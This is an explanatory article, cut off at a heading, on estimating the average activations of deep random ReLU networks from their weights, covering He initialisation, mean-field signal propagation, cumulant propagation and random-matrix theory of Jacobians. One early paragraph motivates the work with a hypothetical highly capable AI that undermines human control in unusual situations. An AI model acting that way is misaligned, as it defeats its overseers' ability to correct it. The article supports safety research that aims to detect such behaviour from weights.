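# Predicting average activations in deep random networks from their weights: mean-field theory, random matrices and cumulant propagation

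## What is being predicted, and why is it hard?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer first draws the weights at random, and training then changes them little by little until the network does something useful. Networks with random weights are simple enough to analyse on paper, and mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been doing so since the 1990s. Most of their results concern the typical behaviour of such networks, such as how large the signals inside them become or whether two different inputs still look different after many steps. More recently, researchers have tried to work out the average value of each unit in one particular network.

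### The network

The network in most of this work is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It consists of L layers of n units, or neurons, each; L is the depth of the network and n its width. Every neuron receives all n numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight of its own and adds up the products. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the result is its activation, which goes on to the next layer. The usual nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols, with h⁽⁰⁾ for the input and W⁽ˡ⁾ for the n × n matrix of weights in layer l:

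z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ (pre-activations), h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ˡ⁾) (activations).

Row i of the matrix holds the weights of neuron i.

The variance of the random weights determines whether a signal grows, shrinks or keeps its size as it passes through a deep network. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives the variance that keeps the signal's size constant in ReLU networks. If a layer has n inputs and its weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of a pre-activation is n times the weight variance times the mean square of the incoming activations. A pre-activation is as often negative as positive, so ReLU halves its mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by n/2 times the weight variance. This factor compounds with depth, so a factor of one half shrinks the variance about a billionfold over thirty layers. The factor equals one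 when the weight variance is 2/n, and drawing independent Gaussian weights with this variance is now called He initialisation. In the paper's test, a 30-layer network trained successfully from this initialisation but stalled completely from an older one that ignored the effect of ReLU.

No ReLU precedes the first layer, so a weight variance of 1/n would be enough there. He and colleagues still used 2/n, because an extra factor of two in a single layer does no harm. With inputs of variance 1, the mean square, averaged over the random weights, is therefore 2 for pre-activations and 1 for activations in every layer.

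### The task

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, posed the problem in its present form. Someone hands over the weights of one network. Its inputs are standard Gaussian: n independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all such inputs. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a 2026 competition on a version that asks for the average activation of every neuron in every layer, that is, for

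E[hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(X)], with X standard Gaussian and the weights fixed.

The two versions differ slightly at the end of the network, where Wu and colleagues add a final weight matrix with no ReLU after it and the competition does not.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between each neuron's estimated and true average, averaged over the neurons. The competition scored only the last layer of networks with width 256 and depth 8, so an entry had to estimate 256 averages from 8 × 256 × 256 (about 524,000) weights.

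Safety researchers took up the problem because running a highly capable AI system on a huge number of inputs may not reveal whether it would undermine human control in some unusual situation, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC, which works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to answer such questions from the system's weights. It began with random networks because they are the simplest networks and every network starts out random, as its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out.

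### The obvious method

Monte Carlo sampling is the default way to estimate an average of this kind. Draw N random inputs, run each through the network, and average the activations. The estimate has no systematic bias, and its error follows a simple law:

mean squared error = (variance of the activation over inputs) / N.

The typical error is the square root of this, so an answer ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many inputs. Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix takes n² multiplications and about as many additions. The network does this L times, so each input takes about 2n²L floating-point operations (FLOPs), which is 1.05 million at width 256 and depth 8.

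Data from real networks match this count. The competition's public dataset on Hugging Face contains 1,100 random networks of this size, each with reference averages from a billion random inputs. For the first ten networks, the variance over inputs in the last layer, averaged over the neurons, lies between 0.12 and 0.20. With a variance of 0.16, ten thousand inputs leave a mean squared error of 0.000016, or a typical error of 0.004. Each input takes about 1.06 million FLOPs, so ten thousand take about 10 billion.

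The error law for sampling doesn't depend on how the network works, so sampling needs no theory of the network and is as reliable for a trained network as for a random one. This makes it a demanding baseline. Wu and colleagues measure accuracy relative to sampling by dividing every error by the variance over inputs, so a result of 1/1,000 is as accurate as taking a thousand samples.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the alternative a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure and weights instead of inferred from runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the term has no formal definition, but offers as a rough guide that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling altogether.

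### One layer: an exact answer

In the first layer a mechanistic estimate is easy to find, and it is exact. The pre-activation of neuron i is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs, and such a sum is itself Gaussian. Its mean is zero. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights in row i, so its standard deviation σ is the length, or norm, of that row. What remains is the average of ReLU over a Gaussian with mean zero. The negative half contributes nothing and the positive half contributes σ/√(2π), so

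average activation of neuron i = (norm of row i) / √(2π) ≈ 0.399 × (norm of row i).

Under He initialisation the squared norm of a row is a sum of n squared weights with mean 2/n each, so it is close to 2. The norm is therefore close to 1.414 and the average activation close to 1/√π, or 0.564. The average varies between neurons because the sum has a finite number of random terms. The relative spread of the norm is about 1/√(2n), or 4.4% at width 256, so most first-layer averages should fall between 0.51 and 0.61. The first five in the first network of the Hugging Face dataset are all in this range, at 0.518, 0.568, 0.554, 0.591 and 0.540.

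Only the weights show which neuron has 0.518 and which has 0.591. Someone who knows only the width and the initialisation can do no better than guess about 0.564 for every neuron. That guess has a mean squared error of about 0.0006, and sampling needs about 1,100 inputs to match it. Computing the norms removes the error entirely. This means squaring and adding the layer's n² weights, which takes about as much arithmetic as running one input through the layer.

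### Two layers: the Gaussian is gone

A second-layer neuron also computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are the first layer's activations. These are never negative, and each is zero for half of all network inputs. They are also statistically dependent, because every first-layer neuron receives the same n numbers.

The mean of a second-layer pre-activation still follows exactly from the first-layer averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent. The method of Wu and colleagues is therefore exact for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. The average after the second ReLU is harder to predict because it depends on the whole distribution of the pre-activation, which is no longer Gaussian.

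An exact calculation could go through every combination of first-layer neurons switched on and off, since the pre-activation is a linear function of the network's input for each combination. But 256 neurons have 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or roughly 10⁷⁷. AIcrowd accordingly describes the target as having no closed form and uses long sampling runs as its reference.

The practical way out is to approximate. A second-layer pre-activation adds up 256 contributions, no one of which dominates, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to be nearly Gaussian. If one treats it as exactly Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average activation is

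μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. With μ = 0 this reduces to the first-layer formula.

In the second layer, μ is not zero. The first-layer activations all have averages near 0.564, and each second-layer neuron combines them with its own random weights, some positive and some negative. As a result, μ varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of about 0.80, while a typical neuron's pre-activation varies over inputs with a standard deviation of about 1.17. (The squares of the two add up to 2, the mean square that He initialisation maintains.) The formula gives an average activation of about 0.97 for a neuron with μ = 0.80 and about 0.17 for one with μ = −0.80. These averages differ by a factor of almost six, compared with differences of 4% in the first layer.

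The calculation of σ also has to account for dependence between neurons. Two first-layer pre-activations have a typical correlation of only 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, but the variance of a second-layer pre-activation includes a term for each of the 32,640 pairs of first-layer neurons. By a rough calculation, these terms together raise or lower the variance by about 6%, so a method that ignores them gets σ slightly wrong for each neuron. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* attributes the difficulty of deep networks to the dependencies between neurons, which accumulate from layer to layer.

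Cumulants, a family of statistics of a distribution, can describe what the Gaussian approximation leaves out. The first cumulant of a random quantity is its mean, and the second cumulants of a set of quantities are their variances and covariances. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average of the product XYZ minus the part that the means and covariances account for. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. All cumulants from the third on are zero for a Gaussian, so their size shows how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For a single quantity, the third cumulant measures lopsidedness, and it is about 0.33 for a standard Gaussian after ReLU. Wu and colleagues prove, for random networks with polynomial activation functions, that the higher cumulants of the pre-activations shrink as the width grows. They are not zero at any fixed width, so the predicted second-layer averages are slightly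 wrong, and the third-layer predictions start from those values.

### Two kinds of prediction

The guess of 0.564 for every first-layer neuron is an ensemble average, which is taken over random draws of the weights and describes the typical network of a given width, depth and initialisation. The calculation from the norm of a neuron's row is a fixed-weight prediction, which takes one given set of weights and averages over inputs only. Some of the neural network literature uses older terms from statistical physics, "annealed" for the average over weights and "quenched" for the fixed-weight prediction.

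The gap between the ensemble average and the averages in a particular network widens with depth. In a very wide network with He initialisation, the ensemble average of an activation is 0.564 in every layer. In the last layer of the first network in the Hugging Face dataset, the first five neurons have averages of 0.013, 0.638, 0.530, 0.002 and 2.780. Guessing 0.564 for every neuron at that depth would give a mean squared error of about 0.5. Estimating each neuron's average from its activation on a single random input gives a mean squared error of about 0.16, which is the variance over inputs.

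Ensemble averages are still useful for questions about signal size or trainability, which concern typical networks. Most of the theory gives such averages. *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* describes Neal's seminal 1996 result that the output of a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows, meaning that its values at any set of fixed inputs become jointly Gaussian over the draw of the weights. Mean-field theory, which follows a few averaged quantities through a very wide network, and random-matrix theory, which describes its gradients, also give ensemble averages. Monte Carlo sampling and cumulant propagation instead make predictions for fixed weights. Cumulant propagation carries approximate cumulants from layer to layer without running the network on any input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced it for arithmetic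 circuits in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and Wu and colleagues developed it for random MLPs.

Wu and colleagues estimate each network's average activation from its own fixed weights, but they assess the method over random weights. They compare each estimate with the true average for that network, then average the squared errors over many random networks. Their accuracy guarantee therefore holds on average over random weights, and it may not cover an unusual set of weights, such as training may produce.

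## How do signals change from layer to layer in a very wide random network?

Mean-field theory describes each layer of a very wide random network by two numbers, the average size of the signal and the similarity between the signals that two different inputs produce. A recursion gives each number from the values at the previous layer, so both can be calculated with a few lines of arithmetic, even for a network with millions of weights. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derived these recursions for deep networks by adapting a theory that physicists had developed in the 1980s to study chaos in random neural networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) then extended the theory to gradients and used it to predict how deep a network can be and still train.

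### Why pre-activations are Gaussian over the weights

The theory allows each neuron a bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σw²/n, and the biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σb². Let φ denote the nonlinear function (and no longer the bell curve). The pre-activations are then

zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ φ(zⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + bᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

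He initialisation is the case σw² = 2 and σb² = 0.

Now the input is fixed and the weights vary. Given the activations of layer l − 1, each pre-activation in layer l is a sum of fixed numbers multiplied by independent Gaussian weights, plus a Gaussian bias. It is therefore exactly Gaussian with mean zero. Its variance is σw² times the mean square of the layer l − 1 activations, plus σb². Each neuron has its own weights, so the pre-activations in layer l are independent of one another given those activations.

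Only the mean square of the previous layer's activations is still uncertain, because it depends on the weights of the earlier layers. It is an average over n neurons, so its random fluctuations shrink roughly as 1/√n, and in an infinitely wide network it is a fixed number. The pre-activations are then Gaussian whatever the earlier weights are, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Non-Gaussian weights lead to the same limit through the central limit theorem. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, credit two 2018 papers with extending Neal's one-layer result to deeper networks.

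This is consistent with the finding that a second-layer pre-activation is not Gaussian, because that finding concerns one neuron with fixed weights and varying inputs, whereas here the input is fixed and the weights vary.

The n neurons of a wide layer are in effect n independent draws from the same Gaussian, so a histogram of the layer's pre-activations in a single network has nearly the shape that the theory predicts for one neuron across many networks. Physicists call this property self-averaging. It means that the theory's predictions for whole-layer quantities, such as the mean square of the signal, also hold approximately for a single wide network.

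### The variance map and the correlation map

Let q⁽ˡ⁾ be the mean square of the pre-activations in layer l. The argument above gives the variance map,

q⁽ˡ⁾ = σw² E[φ(√q⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ Z)²] + σb², with Z standard Gaussian.

Poole and colleagues studied how signal size changes between layers mainly for tanh, a smooth function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without biases, a tanh network shrinks every signal towards zero if σw is below 1. If σw is above 1, it enlarges small signals and shrinks large ones, so that all approach the same size. Any nonzero bias variance also produces a single stable size, q*, to which all signals converge. In simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the sizes followed the predicted curves and often came within 1% of q* in four layers.

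For two inputs a and b, let q_ab be the average over neurons of the product of their pre-activations, and let c = q_ab/√(q_a q_b) be their correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the two signals point in the same direction. The pre-activations for a and b are jointly Gaussian by the same argument as before, so

q_ab⁽ˡ⁾ = σw² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σb²,

where u and v are Gaussian with variances q_a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ and q_b⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ and correlation c⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾. Once both signals have reached the size q*, dividing by q* gives the correlation map,

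c⁽ˡ⁾ = f(c⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with f(c) = (σw² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σb²)/q*.

Identical inputs produce identical signals, so c = 1 is always a fixed point of this map. The behaviour of a deep network depends on whether this fixed point attracts or repels values of c just below 1, which correspond to almost identical inputs.

### The slope χ and the two phases

Suppose the pre-activations of two inputs differ by a small random amount dᵢ at neuron i. After the nonlinear function they differ by φ'(zᵢ)dᵢ. The next layer combines these differences with weights of variance σw²/n, so the mean square difference in the next layer is the old one times

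χ = σw² E[φ'(z)²], with z Gaussian of mean 0 and variance q*.

The squared distance between two signals of size q* is 2q*(1 − c) per neuron. Each layer therefore also multiplies 1 − c by χ when 1 − c is small, so χ is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1.

A network with χ below 1 is in the ordered phase, where any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer. Close to the fixed point, 1 − c shrinks as χˡ. Schoenholz and colleagues write this as e^(−l/ξ), where

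ξ = −1/log χ

is the depth scale, the number of layers over which the difference falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With χ = 0.9 the depth scale is 9.5 layers, and with χ = 0.99 it is about 100. Hayou and colleagues plot the output of random networks in this phase, with 20 layers of 300 neurons, over a square of two-dimensional inputs. The output is nearly constant over the whole square.

In the chaotic phase χ is above 1, and nearly identical inputs move apart. In a tanh network, their correlation settles at a value c* below 1, which is the same for every pair of inputs however similar they were at first. The depth scale for reaching c* follows from the slope of the correlation map at c*, so σw² E[φ'(u)φ'(v)] replaces χ in the formula.

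A deep network thus loses information about its inputs in both phases. After many layers, all inputs look identical in the ordered phase and equally different from one another in the chaotic phase, so one can no longer tell from the correlation which inputs were originally alike.

In a tanh network, biases make the signals from different inputs more alike, because each neuron's bias is the same for every input. Large weights drive the signals apart by pushing the pre-activations into the curved part of tanh. Raising σw at a fixed σb therefore takes the network from order to chaos. In simulations by Poole and colleagues, the correlations between signals typically took about 20 layers to approach their limit, while the sizes of the signals took about 4.

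Criticality, or the edge of chaos, is the boundary between the phases, where χ = 1 and the depth scale is infinite. Correlations still approach a limit there, but as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) singles out one point on the critical line, where the limiting signal size is zero. The signal size also converges as a power of the depth at this point, while it converges exponentially on the rest of the line. The paper recommends initialising at this point because the limiting correlation still depends on the correlation of the original inputs. This makes sense for a function like tanh, which is almost linear near zero, because a linear layer leaves correlations unchanged.

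### What happens to a circle of inputs

Poole and colleagues used the theory to study how complicated the functions computed by deep random networks are. They sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks of width 1,000 and followed the closed curve it becomes in each layer's n-dimensional space. They measured the curve's length and its curvature, which is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a given point.

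If one simply enlarges a circle, its length grows and its curvature falls by the same factor. The product of the two, the total amount by which the curve turns, stays at one full turn. A nonlinear network behaves differently. Each layer multiplies the length of a small piece of the curve by √χ. For the curvature κ (rescaled so that it does not depend on the width), Poole and colleagues derive

(κ⁽ˡ⁾)² = (κ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)²/χ + 3χ₂/χ², with χ₂ = σw² E[φ''(z)²].

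The term with 1/χ comes from stretching, which flattens the curve when χ is above 1. The other term comes from the bend in tanh, which adds new curvature in every layer. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance at κ² = 3χ₂/(χ(χ − 1)). From then on the curvature stays the same but the curve keeps getting longer, so its total turning grows exponentially with depth. With χ = 1.5, for example, the curve is 7.6 times as long after ten layers. The simulations matched the predicted lengths and curvatures.

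A network with one hidden layer cannot do this. Poole and colleagues prove that, for a bounded, non-decreasing function such as tanh, the length of the curve (in the same rescaled units) grows at most as the square root of the width. They also fitted random target functions by linear regression on the outputs of their networks. Deeper networks captured the rapidly varying parts of the targets, but widening a single hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not help capture them.

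These results describe typical random functions. They don't show that training can find a useful function among them, and the stretching that makes the chaotic phase so expressive also makes training harder.

### Gradients grow or shrink by the same factor

Training changes each weight according to a gradient, the derivative of the network's error with respect to that weight. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the gradients layer by layer from the output back to the input. If δᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the derivative of the error with respect to the pre-activation of neuron i in layer l, then

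δᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = φ'(zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ δⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

A small disturbance moving forward is multiplied by φ' and then by the weight matrix. The gradient moving backward is multiplied by the same two factors, except that the matrix is transposed, which does not change the variance of its entries. So if all layers have the same width, each step back multiplies the mean square of δ by σw² E[φ'(z)²], which is again χ. Gradients vanish exponentially towards the early layers in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size at criticality. Over 240 layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks the mean square by a factor of about a hundred billion, and a χ of 1.1 enlarges it by a factor of about nine billion.

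Schoenholz and colleagues checked this on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using the error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and varying σw² from 1 to 4. The squared size of the gradient changed exponentially from layer to layer, over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. They attribute the departures from the theory near criticality mainly to the networks' finite width. The factor χ predicts only the mean square of the gradient, and predicting the full spread of gradient sizes requires random-matrix theory.

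Each weight matrix helps produce the pre-activations, and its transpose propagates the gradient backward, so φ'(z) and the gradient depend on some of the same weights. The derivation by Schoenholz and colleagues ignores this dependence and treats the weights in the backward pass as an independent draw. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) states this gradient independence assumption explicitly and replaces each transposed weight matrix in backpropagation with a fresh random copy.

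Greg Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) later proved that the substitution gives the right answer for MLPs. Yang writes the forward and backward passes as a tensor program, a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied coordinate by coordinate. His central theorem describes what every vector in such a program looks like as the width goes to infinity, even when the program uses a matrix more than once.

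Informally, each pre-activation depends slightly on every weight that feeds into it. When the gradient comes back through the same weights, n of these small effects add up and could shift it systematically. Reuse is harmless because the shift is proportional to an average that is zero if the final layer's weights have mean zero and are independent of all the others. Yang's 2019 proof requires such a final layer and excludes networks that use a transposed weight matrix in the forward pass. It also does not cover batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling signals during training, although simulations agree with the assumption there too. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a second proof under a condition that it calls the Simple GIA Check.

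### How deep a network can be and still train

Schoenholz and colleagues reasoned that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output and information about the error reaches the early layers. The depth scale of the correlations should therefore limit how deep a trainable network can be. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with σw² between 1 and 4 and σb² = 0.05. They used two training algorithms and two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They recorded the accuracy on the training data after a fixed number of steps, from 200 to 14,000 in the main experiments.

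The boundary between networks that trained and networks that failed lay at about six times the depth scale:

L ≲ 6ξ.

At this depth, the gap between the correlation of two inputs and its limit has shrunk by a factor of about 400 (e⁶ ≈ 403). In the ordered phase, this depth is about 57 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 600 when χ is 0.99. The boundary looked much the same for both datasets, both algorithms and different training times. Networks near criticality also trained faster.

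The factor of six comes from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues do not explain it. They call the limit universal, but they tested it only on fully connected networks and image classification. The limit concerns whether a network can fit its training data, not how well it then performs on new data.

In the chaotic phase and near criticality, gradients can fail for two reasons. They may have the wrong size, which depends on χ, or they may no longer reflect how the inputs are related, which depends on the depth scale of the correlations. Dropout lets us distinguish these causes. This training technique sets a random selection of activations to zero, chosen anew for each input, and scales up the rest to compensate. If a share ρ of the activations survives, the variance map behaves as if the weight variance were σw²/ρ, so a suitable σw can still keep the gradients at a stable size.

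Two copies of the same input lose different activations, so their correlation falls below 1, and c = 1 is no longer a fixed point whatever the weight variance. In a network without biases, two identical signals have correlation ρ after one layer. The critical point disappears, and the depth scale is finite for every choice of σw and σb.

Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 99%, 98% and 94% of the activations kept. Even with 99% kept, networks deeper than about 100 layers did not train. The depth scale of the correlations correctly predicted which networks trained, although the gradients near the old critical point stayed stable in size. This is good evidence that the loss of information about the inputs limits training even when the gradients are stable.

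*Dropout Universality* (2026) describes what remains of critical behaviour when a small amount of dropout is used. The correlation map has a fixed point slightly below 1, and the depth scale depends on both the amount of dropout and the distance from the old critical point. The analysis suggests using most of the dropout near the input. For ReLU networks, *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) calculates how deep a network with a slightly wrong weight variance can be before its signals become too large or too small for a computer to represent. Near criticality, this depth exceeds the depth of most networks used in practice, so dropout can erase the differences between inputs well before signal size becomes a problem.

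### ReLU with He initialisation

Schoenholz and colleagues leave out ReLU, because its output has no upper limit and the variance map may have no stable fixed point. The map itself is simple, because ReLU halves the mean square:

q⁽ˡ⁾ = (σw²/2) q⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + σb².

The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so E[φ'(z)²] is one half and χ = σw²/2. He initialisation makes χ equal to 1 and is therefore critical, although He and colleagues did not analyse correlations when they derived it. Hayou and colleagues show that it is the only critical choice for ReLU. They call it a "weak" edge of chaos because each signal keeps its initial size instead of approaching a common one.

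In ReLU networks without biases, the weight variance affects only the sizes of signals and gradients. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant rescales every signal but leaves the correlations unchanged, so larger weights cannot produce a chaotic phase in which inputs stay apart. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) finds two phases for independent weights, with the boundary at σw² = 2. It also finds that a chaotic phase appears if the weights are negatively correlated with one another.

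The correlation map for ReLU has an exact formula,

f(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Two unrelated inputs start at c = 0 and have a correlation of f(0) = 1/π, or 0.318, after one layer. They become more alike because activations are never negative, so both signals share a positive average. Exactly opposite inputs, with c = −1, have a correlation of 0 after one layer and then follow the same path one step behind. Applying the formula repeatedly from c = 0 gives these values:

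| ReLU layers passed | Correlation c | 1 − c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.319 |
| 8 | 0.834 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.929 | 0.071 |
| 32 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Even at criticality, then, a deep ReLU network makes all inputs look alike, though it does so gradually. Close to c = 1 the map is approximately

1 − f(c) ≈ (1 − c) − (2√2/3π)(1 − c)^(3/2).

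The slope at c = 1 is exactly 1, so the difference 1 − c doesn't shrink by a constant factor. Each layer removes an amount proportional to its 3/2 power, which becomes a smaller and smaller share of what is left. Solving this recursion for large l gives

1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44.4/l²,

the rate that Hayou and colleagues prove. The formula is still inaccurate at moderate depths. It gives 0.173 at 16 layers and 0.043 at 32, against actual values of 0.071 and 0.025. Replacing l by l + 10 brings it to within 10% at both depths. Other activation functions lead to other rates.

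### What the correlation map says about average activations

The correlation map also predicts how much a layer's activations vary over inputs, and how much its neurons' average activations differ from one another. In a network with fixed weights, let mᵢ be the average activation of neuron i over inputs. For two independent random inputs, the product of the neuron's two activations averages mᵢ². Averaged over the layer's neurons, this product is the correlation c times the mean square activation, which is 1 under He initialisation with inputs of variance 1. The average of mᵢ² over the neurons is therefore c, and the remaining 1 − c of the mean square activation is the variance of the activations over inputs.

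Two standard Gaussian inputs of 256 numbers are almost unrelated, with a typical correlation of 0.06, so the table's eight-layer row should describe the networks in the competition. It predicts a variance over inputs of 0.166, well inside the range of 0.12 to 0.20 in the Hugging Face data. The theory also predicts how much the neurons' averages vary. Their mean is 0.564, so their variance is c − 0.564² = c − 0.318, which is about 0.52 after eight layers. This explains the large error of the uniform guess in the last layer.

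As depth grows, a neuron's activation therefore depends less on the input and more on the neuron's own average. After 32 layers, only 2.5% of the mean square activation comes from variation over inputs. In an infinitely wide network, the variance of the averages across neurons rises from zero in the first layer towards 0.68. Mean-field theory predicts this variance correctly, but it still estimates each neuron's average as 0.564.

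## What does random-matrix theory add about gradients?

Even when χ = 1 keeps the average size of gradients stable, a deep network may greatly enlarge some components of a gradient during backpropagation and shrink nearly all the others to almost zero. Random-matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues and singular values of large random matrices, predicts how unevenly the network scales these components.

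### The Jacobian and its singular values

The input-output Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, it is a product with two factors for each layer,

J = D⁽ᴸ⁾W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾,

where W⁽ˡ⁾ is the weight matrix of layer l and D⁽ˡ⁾ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes φ'(zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) of its neurons. Multiplying a small change in the input by J gives the change in the output. Multiplying a gradient at the output by the transpose of J carries it back to the input.

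A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For J, the mean of the squared singular values is χᴸ. At criticality this mean is 1, so a gradient in a random direction roughly keeps its length. But the mean is also 1 if one squared singular value in a hundred is 100 and all the others are zero. Backpropagation would then confine every gradient to the same few directions, and the rest of the information about the error would be lost. Even in less extreme cases, the training steps have to be small enough for the most stretched direction, which makes learning slow in all the others.

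In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) therefore studied dynamical isometry, a stricter condition than criticality. This condition requires all singular values of J to be close to 1, so that every gradient keeps its length and any two gradients keep the angle between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had introduced the term for linear networks, which have no activation function.

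### How free probability gives the spectrum of a product

The squared singular values of a matrix M are the eigenvalues of MᵀM. For a product M = M₂M₁, they are also the eigenvalues of AB, where A = M₂ᵀM₂ and B = M₁M₁ᵀ. The eigenvalues of A and B alone do not usually determine those of AB, which also depend on whether A stretches or shrinks the directions that B stretches. In a wide random network, however, the directions that one layer stretches are unrelated to those that the next layer stretches, so the eigenvalues of A and B are enough to determine those of AB.

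Dan Voiculescu's theory of free probability makes this idea exact. Let tr(A) be the average eigenvalue of A, and let A₀ be A minus tr(A) times the identity, so that tr(A₀) = 0. Define B₀ in the same way. If A and B are free, tr is zero for every alternating product of A₀ and B₀, such as A₀B₀ or A₀B₀A₀B₀. The full definition requires the same for products that alternate between centred polynomials in A and centred polynomials in B. Random matrices are asymptotically free if they meet this condition in the limit of infinite size.

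Suppose that the eigenvalues of A and B have mean 1 and variances α and β. The mean eigenvalue of AB is tr[(I + A₀)(I + B₀)] = 1. The mean squared eigenvalue is

tr[(I + A₀)(I + B₀)(I + A₀)(I + B₀)] = 1 + α + β,

because freeness removes every term of the expansion except 1, tr(A₀²) and tr(B₀²). The variance of the eigenvalues of AB is therefore α + β. For ordinary independent random numbers with mean 1, the variance of the product would be α + β + αβ. With variances of 1, a product of ten random numbers has variance 1,023, while a product of ten free matrices has variance 10.

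The S-transform extends this calculation from the variance to the whole distribution. It encodes the eigenvalues of a matrix in a function,

S(z) = (1 + z)/(z M⁻¹(z)),

where M⁻¹ is the inverse function of M(z) = m₁/z + m₂/z² + …, and mₖ is the average kth power of the eigenvalues. Its expansion begins

S(z) = (1/m₁)(1 − vz + …),

where v is the relative variance, that is, the variance divided by the squared mean. For free matrices,

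S_AB(z) = S_A(z) S_B(z).

When A and B are free, the average powers of their eigenvalues determine every average power of the eigenvalues of AB. The S-transform encodes these averages in a function, and the S-transform of AB is the product of those of A and B. Comparing the first two terms of the series shows that the means multiply and the relative variances add, as in the calculation above.

To find the spectrum of J, one computes the S-transforms of D² and WᵀW, raises their product to the power L and converts the result back into a distribution. The spectra that Pennington and colleagues calculated this way closely match those of simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer.

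The calculation assumes that the weights and slopes are asymptotically free, even though the slopes depend on the weights through the pre-activations. Collins and Hayase (2021) proved this for random orthogonal weights in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*, and they credit earlier work with the Gaussian case. Their proof rotates each weight matrix without changing the activations for the given input. This confines the dependence between weights and slopes to a single row or column, which is negligible in a very wide network. Asymptotic freeness is a weaker assumption than the gradient independence used in mean-field theory.

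### Gaussian and orthogonal weights in a linear network

In a linear network, J is just the product of the weight matrices. Suppose each is a square matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n. The squared singular values of one such matrix range from 0 to 4, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the S-transform of WᵀW is 1/(1 + z). For L matrices the S-transform is

(1 + z)⁻ᴸ = 1 − Lz + …,

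so the squared singular values of the product have mean 1 and variance L.

The largest squared singular value is (L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹/Lᴸ, or about eL in a deep network. At 100 layers it is 273, so the network stretches one direction about 16.5-fold. Most directions shrink greatly. Pennington and colleagues give the exact density for this case, which implies that more than 90% of the squared singular values are below 0.01 at this depth.

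An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space without changing any length, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a linear network with orthogonal weights has perfect isometry at any depth. Orthogonal initialisation draws each weight matrix uniformly from all orthogonal matrices and then multiplies it by σw. The resulting entries have mean square σw²/n, as Gaussian weights do, and at infinite width the variance and correlation maps are the same for both.

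### Why tanh can reach isometry and ReLU cannot

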